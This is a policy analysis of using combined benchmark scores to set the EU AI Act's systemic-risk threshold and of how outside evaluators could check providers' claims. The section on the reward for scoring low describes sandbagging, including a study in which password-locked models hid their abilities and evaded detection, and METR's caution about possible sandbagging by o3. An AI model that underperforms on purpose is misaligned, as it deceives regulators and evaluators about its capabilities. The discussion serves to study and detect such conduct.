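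Some of the data are plainly wrong. DeepSeek-R1 came 31st out of 33 because it repeatedly ran out of tokens before answering. The table gives its GPQA Diamond score as 7.1%, while Epoch AI measured 71.7%. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has 73.3% on MATH Level 5, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview. The authors filled a few gaps in the table with estimates, which may explain that figure. They call the exercise a proof of concept with many known failures, so the multipliers illustrate the method but are not ready for use. An official could catch some of these errors by checking any score lower than random guessing would give, which is 25% on GPQA Diamond.

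### Screening out weaker models

Most models are clearly not among the most advanced, and the authors would spare their providers the expensive tests. The percentages in their three steps are illustrative:

1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% needs no further testing.
2. The provider runs GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%.
3. The provider runs the remaining benchmarks and calculates the combined score.

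Fourteen of the 33 models in the table would pass the first step. If a model had to meet both cut-offs in the second, 11 would remain, including all nine at or above GPT-4o's level, and the other 22 would avoid the agent tests. The wording leaves some doubt about whether failing one cut-off is enough to exempt a model from those tests.

The screen's weakness is that a falsely low score ends the process early. DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro in its faulty run, so the screen would have excluded it at the first step, and nobody would have had a reason to recheck the score.

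### How the method fares in 2026

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and test instructions every six months. They published the study in October 2025, so revisions would have been due in April and October 2026.

The study's own rule would have required few replacements. The three best scores on GPQA Diamond in September 2026 were 95.5%, 95.2% and 94.7%, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, while Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a top score of 96.3%. All are more than a point below 100%. On a related selection of competition problems, the top three scored between 96.0% and 96.4% in January 2026, according to Vals AI's *MATH 500*. Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model from late 2025, scored 90.1% on MMLU-Pro, and the best published score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% when OpenAI abandoned that benchmark. The top three HumanEval scores in the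 study's own table were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%. It is harder to establish how close the leading models now come to the maximum score on MLE-bench.

On this evidence, none of the five benchmarks with usable figures meets the study's definition of saturation, although the HumanEval scores are old and the MATH Level 5 figures are indirect. However, Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond or MATH 500 on new models because it considers both saturated.

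The rule is too strict for a short test. Two wrong answers out of 198 put a model 1.01 points below the ceiling, so each of the top three models could get only one question wrong. Yet GPQA Diamond no longer distinguishes the best models from much cheaper ones. On Vals AI's list, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash both score 93.43%, although Fable costs about 13 times as much per token. The regulator could lower the ceiling to allow for faulty questions, but the result would then depend on its estimate of the ceiling. With Vals AI's figures, the benchmark is saturated if the ceiling is 95.5% but not if it is 96%.

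A more basic problem is that a fixed reference model becomes outdated. The Act's comparison is with the most advanced models, and GPT-4o dates from May 2024. In Vals AI's list for GPQA Diamond, 118 of 138 entries score higher than the best version of GPT-4o. Keeping GPT-4o as the reference would include many small, cheap models that are not considered advanced.

Hobbhahn and colleagues expected this. They wrote that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would already have been more realistic choices by July 2025, and that the threshold should rise as models improve. It should fall between the weakest model in the "most advanced" group and the strongest one outside it. But the regulator must decide which models belong to the group before it can calculate the threshold, so it can use the score only to apply that decision consistently to new models.

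As the threshold rises, a model can also leave the category because other models have improved, even though it is no less dangerous than before. This follows from the Act's definition and would happen with any method that respects it.

### If nobody checks the inputs

According to the paper, providers can put their own numbers into the formula. Raising or lowering all four benchmark results by one percentage point changes the combined score by about 0.10. If DeepSeek had understated all four results by 12 points, as the hypothetical company Lindholt did on one benchmark, DeepSeek-V3's combined score would have fallen from 1.83, well above GPT-4o's level, to 0.61, well below it.

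Exaggerated scores also matter if they belong to the reference model. If OpenAI had supplied GPT-4o's results and overstated each by five points, the threshold would rise to about 1.50. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B would then fall below it, even though their own scores were correct.

Honest differences between testers can have a similar effect. The study gives GPT-4o a score of 43.9% on GPQA Diamond, while Vals AI lists two versions of the model at 50.3% and 53.8%. Replacing only GPT-4o's score with Vals AI's figures would raise the threshold by 0.2 to 0.3. The regulator would therefore need to test the reference model itself, using the same procedure it requires for the others.

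### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI combines scores differently. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and is based on the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its researchers worked on it, but Epoch has full rights over the index.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the calculation. It estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. The slope describes how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

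expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the formula that CAISI uses to combine benchmarks, with a slope added for each benchmark. A model should score 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should therefore score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

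The curve makes better use of high scores than a weighted sum does. In the weighted sum by Hobbhahn and colleagues, an improvement from 94% to 97% counts as much as one from 50% to 53%. In Epoch's formula, the first improvement implies a gain in capability about six times as large as the second. The weighted sum also has a maximum of 4.90, the result of four perfect scores, while the ECI has no maximum.

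Epoch can score models that were tested on different benchmarks, so it can add hard new benchmarks and keep the old ones. It requires at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% for each model. It also publishes a 90% credible interval, a range that probably contains the model's true value. A regulator could use this interval to see when a model is too close to the threshold to tell which side it is on.

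Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It reports that an earlier version of the index put DeepSeek-R1 at 138 and GPT-4o at about 129, the reverse of their order in the JRC study. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives September 2026 scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator could set the threshold a few points below the leading model's score, so that it would rise without anyone picking a new reference model. The regulator would still have to justify the number of points.

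Which model ranks highest depends on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for particular fields, and on software engineering Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164. Artificial Analysis has the two models tied in its general index. These differences would not matter for a threshold well below both models, but they could determine whether a specialised model reaches the threshold. Epoch AI warns that such models may get a low general score despite being very capable in their own field.

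The ECI includes some scores that developers report themselves, so it does not remove the need to check their claims either. Epoch acknowledges that these scores may be cherry-picked, and reduces the bias by adding results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards. Epoch also recalculates all values when new data arrive, so a model's value can shift even if nobody has tested it again. A company would struggle to plan around a legal status that could change in this way. The Commission could avoid the problem by freezing the values between updates.

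### The reward for scoring low

A provider near this threshold saves money if its model scores below it. According to Hobbhahn and colleagues, a company can lower the score by training the model to do worse on the tests or by testing a capable model badly.

The screening steps make both easier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.5% on MMLU-Pro and had a combined score of 1.78. With its other results unchanged, it would have had to lose 30 points on MMLU-Pro to bring its combined score below GPT-4o's, but only 13 to fail the first screening step. The regulator could reduce this temptation by giving the full set of tests to a random sample of the models that fail the screen.

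The authors expect reputation to deter some companies from deliberately lowering their scores, because customers also look at these benchmarks and may take a low score as a sign of a poor model. But that works only if customers see the score, and a provider can send a low result to the Commission without publishing it. The authors would also ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and use statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect breaches. Statistical methods for detecting leaked questions are not yet reliable enough for this.

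Detailed instructions leave little room for bad testing on question-and-answer benchmarks, but they leave more on agent tasks. If the regulator gets a substantially better result using the provider's claimed methods, the regulator's result counts. This is the most useful of the measures against a poor test setup. It fails when the model performs below its ability, because the model may do the same in the regulator's run.

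*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) shows how hard sandbagging is to detect. A red team of researchers built models that hid their ability unless the prompt contained a password, and a blue team had limited time to work out which models were sandbagging. The blue team classified one of five models correctly, then two of five in a second round in which it could also train them. The sandbagging models imitated weaker ones well enough to escape tests that looked only at their answers. Several methods also raised false alarms because of harmless quirks in other models.

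Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Every sandbagging model showed its full ability after the researchers trained it on a single correct demonstration of the same kind of task. An official may therefore be able to find out what a model can do without proving that it was holding back. A large jump in score after training is weaker evidence of intent, since an honest model may also improve.

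The Commission could demand the necessary access to the weights in an evaluation under Article 92, and its testers should train the model on questions that are not in the test, to avoid leaking it. The researchers recommend that developers investigate how practical this training is. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to fix than a model that underperforms because of its reasoning about its situation. But a real sandbagging model may have a sense of itself that helps some detection methods work.

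### What common benchmarks cover

Even an accurate measure of general ability may not reveal whether a model can help with a cyberattack or escape human control. Prandi and colleagues examined how often common benchmarks test for such risks. They took 13 capabilities and nine propensities (behavioral tendencies, such as making things up) from the EU's code of practice. They then had an AI model label each of 194,955 benchmark questions with those the question tested.

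The questions came from MMLU (the older version of MMLU-Pro) and five other benchmarks, which cover social bias, difficult reasoning, common sense, truthfulness and expert knowledge. To choose the AI judge, the researchers compared three models' labels with those that experts had given 597 questions by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts most closely, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

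| Capability | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Processing several kinds of media | 9,502 |
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Cyber offence | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) knowledge | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

The largest number in the table is misleading, since most of the questions included in it only describe pictures or diagrams in words. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, and a question could count towards both. Many of the questions about making things up were ordinary factual questions, included because a wrong answer was treated as a made-up one.

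The choice of benchmarks explains part of the gap. Prandi and colleagues left out tests that focus purely on coding or mathematics, and their collection includes none of the six items in the JRC study's basket. MLE-bench, in which agents do machine-learning engineering, seems relevant to automated AI research, so including it might have changed that zero. The researchers deliberately looked at benchmarks that companies commonly cite in public, though they know that companies also commission more specialised tests from outside evaluators.

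The check against human experts provides little evidence of how well the judge recognises questions in the rarest categories. If only 17 of almost 195,000 questions concern CBRN knowledge, a sample of 597 would probably contain none. The researchers argue that the gaps are too large for the judge's errors to matter.

Some of the labels also look wrong. The judge marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully, and the same number as tests of whether it makes things up. The exam consists of expert-level academic questions, so these counts look more like a bias in the judge's labelling than a real feature of the exam. These labels supply more than half of the 3,396 questions that the paper counts towards CBRN risk, so the true coverage is probably even thinner than the paper suggests.

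### A second trigger

A regulator that relied on general ability alone could miss a weaker model with one dangerous skill. To address this, Vanschoren, a co-author of the capability score, proposes two triggers for classifying a model as having systemic risk in a separate study for the JRC. One is the capability score, and the other is evidence from safety benchmarks that the model tends to cause particular harms or is easy to misuse.

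To limit the cost, every model would first take the capability tests and some inexpensive tests for manipulation and loss of control, which could include conversations with simulated users. Models that exceeded the capability threshold, and weaker models meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then take safety benchmarks for specific risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A group of experts from several disciplines would set the threshold and decide which early results count as warning signs.

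Vanschoren acknowledges that the second trigger depends on tests that are still immature. He considers cybersecurity fairly well covered, but says tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. One of his examples is OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one AI model tries to persuade another to send it money. He cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, many of which cover only narrow problems or rely on questions that AI models wrote. Because fixed tests can miss dangers nobody foresaw, he also wants human experts to keep probing the models.

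Safety benchmarks may add less independent information than the proposal assumes. Prandi and colleagues cite research suggesting that high scores on them often reflect general ability. Many also measure how well a model refuses harmful requests. The Commission disregards safeguards when it classifies models, so a good result on such a test could not exempt a capable model, although a bad result could count against a weaker one.

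The weaker model is also harder to fit into the Act. Since it would lack high-impact capabilities, the Commission would probably have to designate it individually and argue that its impact was equivalent.

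## Using external evaluators in the meantime

A common capability score is only as reliable as the results it is based on, and the AI Office's small safety unit cannot check many results alone. While the Commission's contractors work on a reference procedure, outsiders could do some of the checking: experts appointed by the Commission, evaluators hired by the provider, organisations that track benchmarks publicly, and government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

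### Who pays and what each evaluator can see

| Evaluator | Who pays | Access | What it may publish | What it could establish about the 86% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts appointed by the Commission | The Commission | Whatever the Commission orders, up to that of the provider's own staff | Nothing by right; they report to the Commission | How the original test went, whether a re-run matches, whether the score reflects ability, and whether the tested model is the one on sale |
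| Evaluators hired by the provider | Usually the provider | Whatever the provider grants | Whatever the contract allows | Whether a re-run matches; the rest only if the provider opens its records |
| Public benchmark trackers | Donors, customers or AI companies | Ordinary paid access, or downloaded weights | Their own results | Whether a re-run matches; some evidence about ability and about later changes to the model |
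| Government institutes | Taxpayers | By agreement with the developer, or downloaded weights | Their own reports, within any terms agreed for access | Whether a re-run matches and, with private tests, whether the score reflects ability |

Public trackers such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis are the easiest to use, because they already re-run benchmarks and publish the results. They don't need permission to test a model that is on sale. But they cannot see the company's logs, so they could not discover that the 86% was the best of five runs.

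Government institutes depend on the developer's goodwill to test a closed model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that AISI has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. AISI also concentrates on risk, so it is more likely to test whether a model can attack a network than to check a score on science questions.

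In July 2026 the institutes' international network, to which the EU belongs, issued guidance that any third-party evaluator can use. According to UK AISI, it covers how to choose benchmarks that suit the question, keep model settings and scoring criteria comparable between testers, and bring out a model's full ability. An official who had to defend a re-run could cite this guidance, though it is not an official EU test method.

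Evaluators hired by the provider may see more than a paying customer, but often not enough. Uuk notes that when METR tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. METR therefore could not rule out that o3 was capable of more than its scores showed.

Only the Commission's experts could answer all the questions about a score, and they could do so only if officials also requested the original logs. But these experts are the hardest to bring in, because the Commission must first have grounds for an evaluation.

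### Rules for the Commission's experts

The European Commission's text of Article 92 requires independent experts to meet the same criteria as members of the scientific panel. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which adds the details, entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026).

Under Article 3 of the European Commission's regulation, officials who assess an expert's independence must take into account:

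- shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources
- earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission
- contracts with the provider under test, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation

None of these automatically disqualifies an evaluator. Suppose a laboratory did paid testing for one AI company eight months ago, and the Commission wants it to check another company's claimed benchmark score of 86%. The old contract is one of the things listed above, but the Commission may decide that it does not matter in this case.

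Experts must remain independent throughout the appointment and declare their interests. The provider can object to an expert, but it has no veto. The Commission may end an appointment if the provider's objections "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria, if a change in the expert's circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

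Under Article 4, the Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, hire experts through public procurement, or publish a call for expressions of interest. It may use the responses to the call to build a standing list, from which it can later appoint experts without another selection procedure. Appointing panel members is probably the quickest route for a disputed benchmark score, since the panel already exists.

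### The comparison with medicines and food

In an April 2026 comparison by Uuk, the Future of Life Institute found the draft of these rules weaker than the rules for experts who advise the EU on medicines and food. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. The restrictions also cover consultancy and strategic advice, even without a contract or payment. The European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests from the previous five years, including investments, research funding and intellectual property. Both agencies publish experts' declarations of interests.

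Uuk objected that the draft focused on formal contracts and neglected other ties, such as research funding, advisory roles and access to a provider's computing power. A university group that runs its experiments on free computing credits from an AI company may be as dependent on it as a paid contractor. He also noted that the draft did not require experts to declare their interests, and asked for power to end an appointment. The adopted regulation requires the declarations and includes the power to end appointments, but Article 3 does not require the Commission to publish the declarations.

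The Institute did not simply want stricter rules. Because so few people are qualified, it proposed that until 2 August 2028, people could become evaluators straight after leaving an AI company. They would have to give up all current ties, declare those of the past three years, and stay away from jobs with providers for 12 months after their appointment. Stricter rules on past ties would then apply. Here is how the adopted rule and the proposal would treat four cases:

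| The expert... | Adopted Article 3 | Proposal until August 2028 | Proposal after August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left the company under test six months ago | The Commission weighs it | Allowed | Excluded |
| did conflicting work for a rival eight months ago | The Commission weighs it | Allowed | Excluded |
| advised the company under test two years ago | The Commission may weigh it | Allowed | The Commission weighs it |
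| joins the company under test six months after the appointment | No restriction | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The case for a lighter start is reasonable, because someone who has recently run benchmarks at a large AI company knows where it keeps discarded runs and which settings raise a score. But the proposal would also let an engineer who helped produce the 86% figure leave the company and check that figure for the Commission, so it needs an exception for people who worked on the test in question.

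The last row of the table matters most in a small field, because an expert who hopes to work for the company next year has a reason to be lenient now. The adopted Article 3 does not limit later employment.

### Scoring the evaluators that providers hire

The AI Office is developing separate requirements for evaluators engaged by providers. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited experts to a workshop on these requirements and expressly excluded the scientific panel and the experts the Commission appoints itself. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard for working for providers but not the standard for working for the Commission, or the reverse.

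The workshop took place online on 15 July. The Office had selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 took part. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October with a report on the workshop, the Office proposed to score evaluators on two sets of criteria:

- **Qualification:** knowledge of the field in question, such as biology or cybersecurity, and the skills to evaluate systemic risks.
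- **Independence:** freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

Participants generally welcomed the proposal but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The Office replied during the workshop and in the non-binding report, which sets out its current views. It said it aims to communicate "(parts of)" a scoring system, so it may not disclose all of it.

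The Office chose participants for their experience in testing models or their work on AI governance, so some were probably commenting on rules that would apply to their own organisations. This is hard to avoid in such a small field, but it is a reason to treat the positive response with some caution.

If the Office adds qualification and independence into a single score, the total can hide an evaluator's financial dependence on a provider. A highly skilled evaluator that gets most of its income from one provider could outscore a less experienced evaluator with no such ties. Publishing two separate scores, with a minimum for each, would avoid this.

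The criteria would need to change for benchmark claims. An evaluator with excellent biologists might be rated highly even if nobody on its staff can calculate a paired confidence interval, and a good benchmark tracker might be rated poorly because it does not study systemic risk. The AI Office could add a practical test by giving each applicant a model with a known benchmark score and asking them to reproduce it.

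### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded evaluation, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* from 27 November 2026 uses this definition and announces an online workshop on the approach in January 2027.

Embedded evaluation became common policy among the leading companies within a few months. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, under public and political pressure, promised in September 2026 to embed evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had received embedded access, and compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside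 large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) explains that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

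The comparison with bank examiners makes AI companies seem more strictly supervised than they are. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas an AI company decides which evaluators to admit and agrees the terms with them. Martino Lena mentions that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, which would be closer to the banking model.

These arrangements exist to assess risk, but the same access would be very useful for checking benchmark claims. An evaluator inside the company could look up every benchmark run, see which version of the model produced the published score, and ask the engineers why they chose the prompt. In the earlier example, Corvane scored 81% with its planned setup but published 86%. An embedded evaluator could find the 81% run in an afternoon.

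However, the scope of the work may not include marketing claims, and six people looking for signs of dangerous behaviour have more important work than checking a score on science questions. A benchmark claim also matters most in the days after a launch, so even a short delay in publishing the finding could make it useless to customers. A company might also regard its unpublished runs as confidential and redact the evidence that its published score was selective.

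The companies least likely to host evaluators may be those the AI Office most needs to check. Lindholt, which reported an unusually low score to avoid the systemic-risk category, would gain nothing by hosting an evaluator who could find its 80% result.

The January workshop will consider many of the open questions. The Commission asks what access evaluators should have, including to training data and models used only inside the company, and on what grounds a provider might redact or delay a report. It also asks whether reports should indicate what the provider has removed and whether the removal affects the conclusions. Readers would then at least know that runs were missing. Other possible topics are cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators, to keep them from becoming too close to the provider's staff.

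For benchmark claims, the workshop could agree to add a standard clause that lets embedded evaluators confirm the number of runs, the rule for choosing which run to publish, and the version tested. Evaluators could do this without revealing a company's code or training methods.

### Money, jobs and the next invitation

Critics worry that evaluators who depend on AI companies will be too lenient with them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. The article also cites research on financial auditing which found that such incentives systematically bias results in favour of management, even without outright fraud.

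Kalkar and colleagues compare the evaluation market with the credit rating market before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. An AI company could similarly hire five testers to run a benchmark and publish only the highest score. This would inflate the score even if every tester were honest, just as picking the best of five internal runs does.

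Their remedy is to have companies fund evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Companies would pay a compulsory fee into a common fund, and an independent administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block. They take the idea partly from the US body that oversees company auditors, which is funded by mandatory fees.

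Re-running benchmarks would use only a small part of such a fund. At September 2026 prices, running five 500-task benchmarks on Claude Fable 5.1, with eight attempts at each task, would cost about $150,000. But the EU would probably need new legislation to impose the fee, so the fund would be of little help to officials dealing with disputed scores today.

Evaluators have proposed their own rules in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It says that AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators or have other significant business with them. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their methods, access and terms. The letter also says companies should admit several organisations and let them explain where they disagree. These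 conditions would prevent the most obvious abuses, but the company would still choose which evaluators to admit.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the employment check in AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose when a competitor owns part of them, but it doesn't expressly stop the competitor from controlling them. It also allows evaluators' donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

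His most difficult objection is that an evaluator may soften a report for fear that the company will not invite it back, even if it takes no money. Better disclosure cannot solve this, because there is no payment or shareholding to disclose. A legal right to test the model would solve it, but of the evaluators discussed here, only those working for the Commission have one.

Kalkar and colleagues also worry that evaluators share the developers' outlook and will therefore focus on developers' questions and neglect everyone else's. The pool of evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the companies they test, and many in the two groups know each other and think alike about risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* similarly warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Kalkar and colleagues work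 for organisations in this field, including the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which might benefit from a compulsory market for evaluations.

These conflicts matter less when other people can repeat the check. If an evaluator friendly to the company reports that a re-run gave 86%, anyone with paid access can repeat the test and expose a false result, but the public can't check the evaluator's claim that the company's logs are complete. The Commission could therefore accept re-runs from almost any competent tester and reserve its own experts, who have stricter duties, for the records that nobody else can see.

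Two of the paper's suggestions would help with benchmark claims no matter who does the testing. Evaluators would record their plan before they start, and "insufficient evidence" would count as a valid result. A public statement on the 86% claim might then name the model version, report a re-run score of 85%, and add that the company had not supplied the logs for its other runs. This would prevent the company from presenting a partial check as full confirmation.

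### Would a mandate outrun the supply of evaluators?

The main practical argument against compulsory outside assessment is the shortage of qualified evaluators. A provider that had to wait months for one might delay a model's release for no safety reason, or hire an unqualified evaluator to meet the requirement.

The think tank interface proposed a compromise for the EU's code of practice. Third-party assessment would be the default, and a provider would be exempt only if it could not find a qualified assessor after searching for four weeks. The think tank argued that this would give new organisations enough certainty to enter the market. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit assessors, so that providers would trust them with sensitive information.

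The final code similarly requires signatories to use independent external evaluators for systemic risks unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. It suggests searching through a public call open for 20 working days. The requirement applies only to signatories and does not cover ordinary benchmark scores.

Few governments have gone further. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, and found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, only six of them in binding law. Ninety provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party, with some offering a choice between the two. Only two of the binding provisions, Article 55 of the AI Act and an article in South Korea's framework law, apply to the company that built the model. According to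 the survey, even the EU's rules do not require external evaluators.

The survey also found that most provisions name a kind of test without setting a threshold or benchmark. An outside evaluator told to check "performance" would therefore still have to decide what difference from the company's score was acceptable.

These figures show that self-assessment is the norm, but not that a shortage of evaluators is the reason. Some governments prefer light regulation for commercial reasons, and others have not passed their bills yet. The survey also leaves out American state law. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers' catastrophic-risk assessments from 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Those audits could attract new firms to the field, but they could also leave fewer experienced evaluators for Europe in the year when the Future of Life Institute wanted stricter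 independence rules to begin.

The shortage of evaluators is a stronger argument against requiring risk assessments than against requiring benchmark re-runs. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, but several organisations already repeat standard benchmarks whenever a major model comes out. The EU could start by requiring re-runs only from providers that cite benchmark results to escape the systemic-risk category, with the AI Office choosing the outside tester. Probably only a few companies a year would need one. A provider that relied on forecasts could submit re-runs of its smaller models first and test the finished model later.
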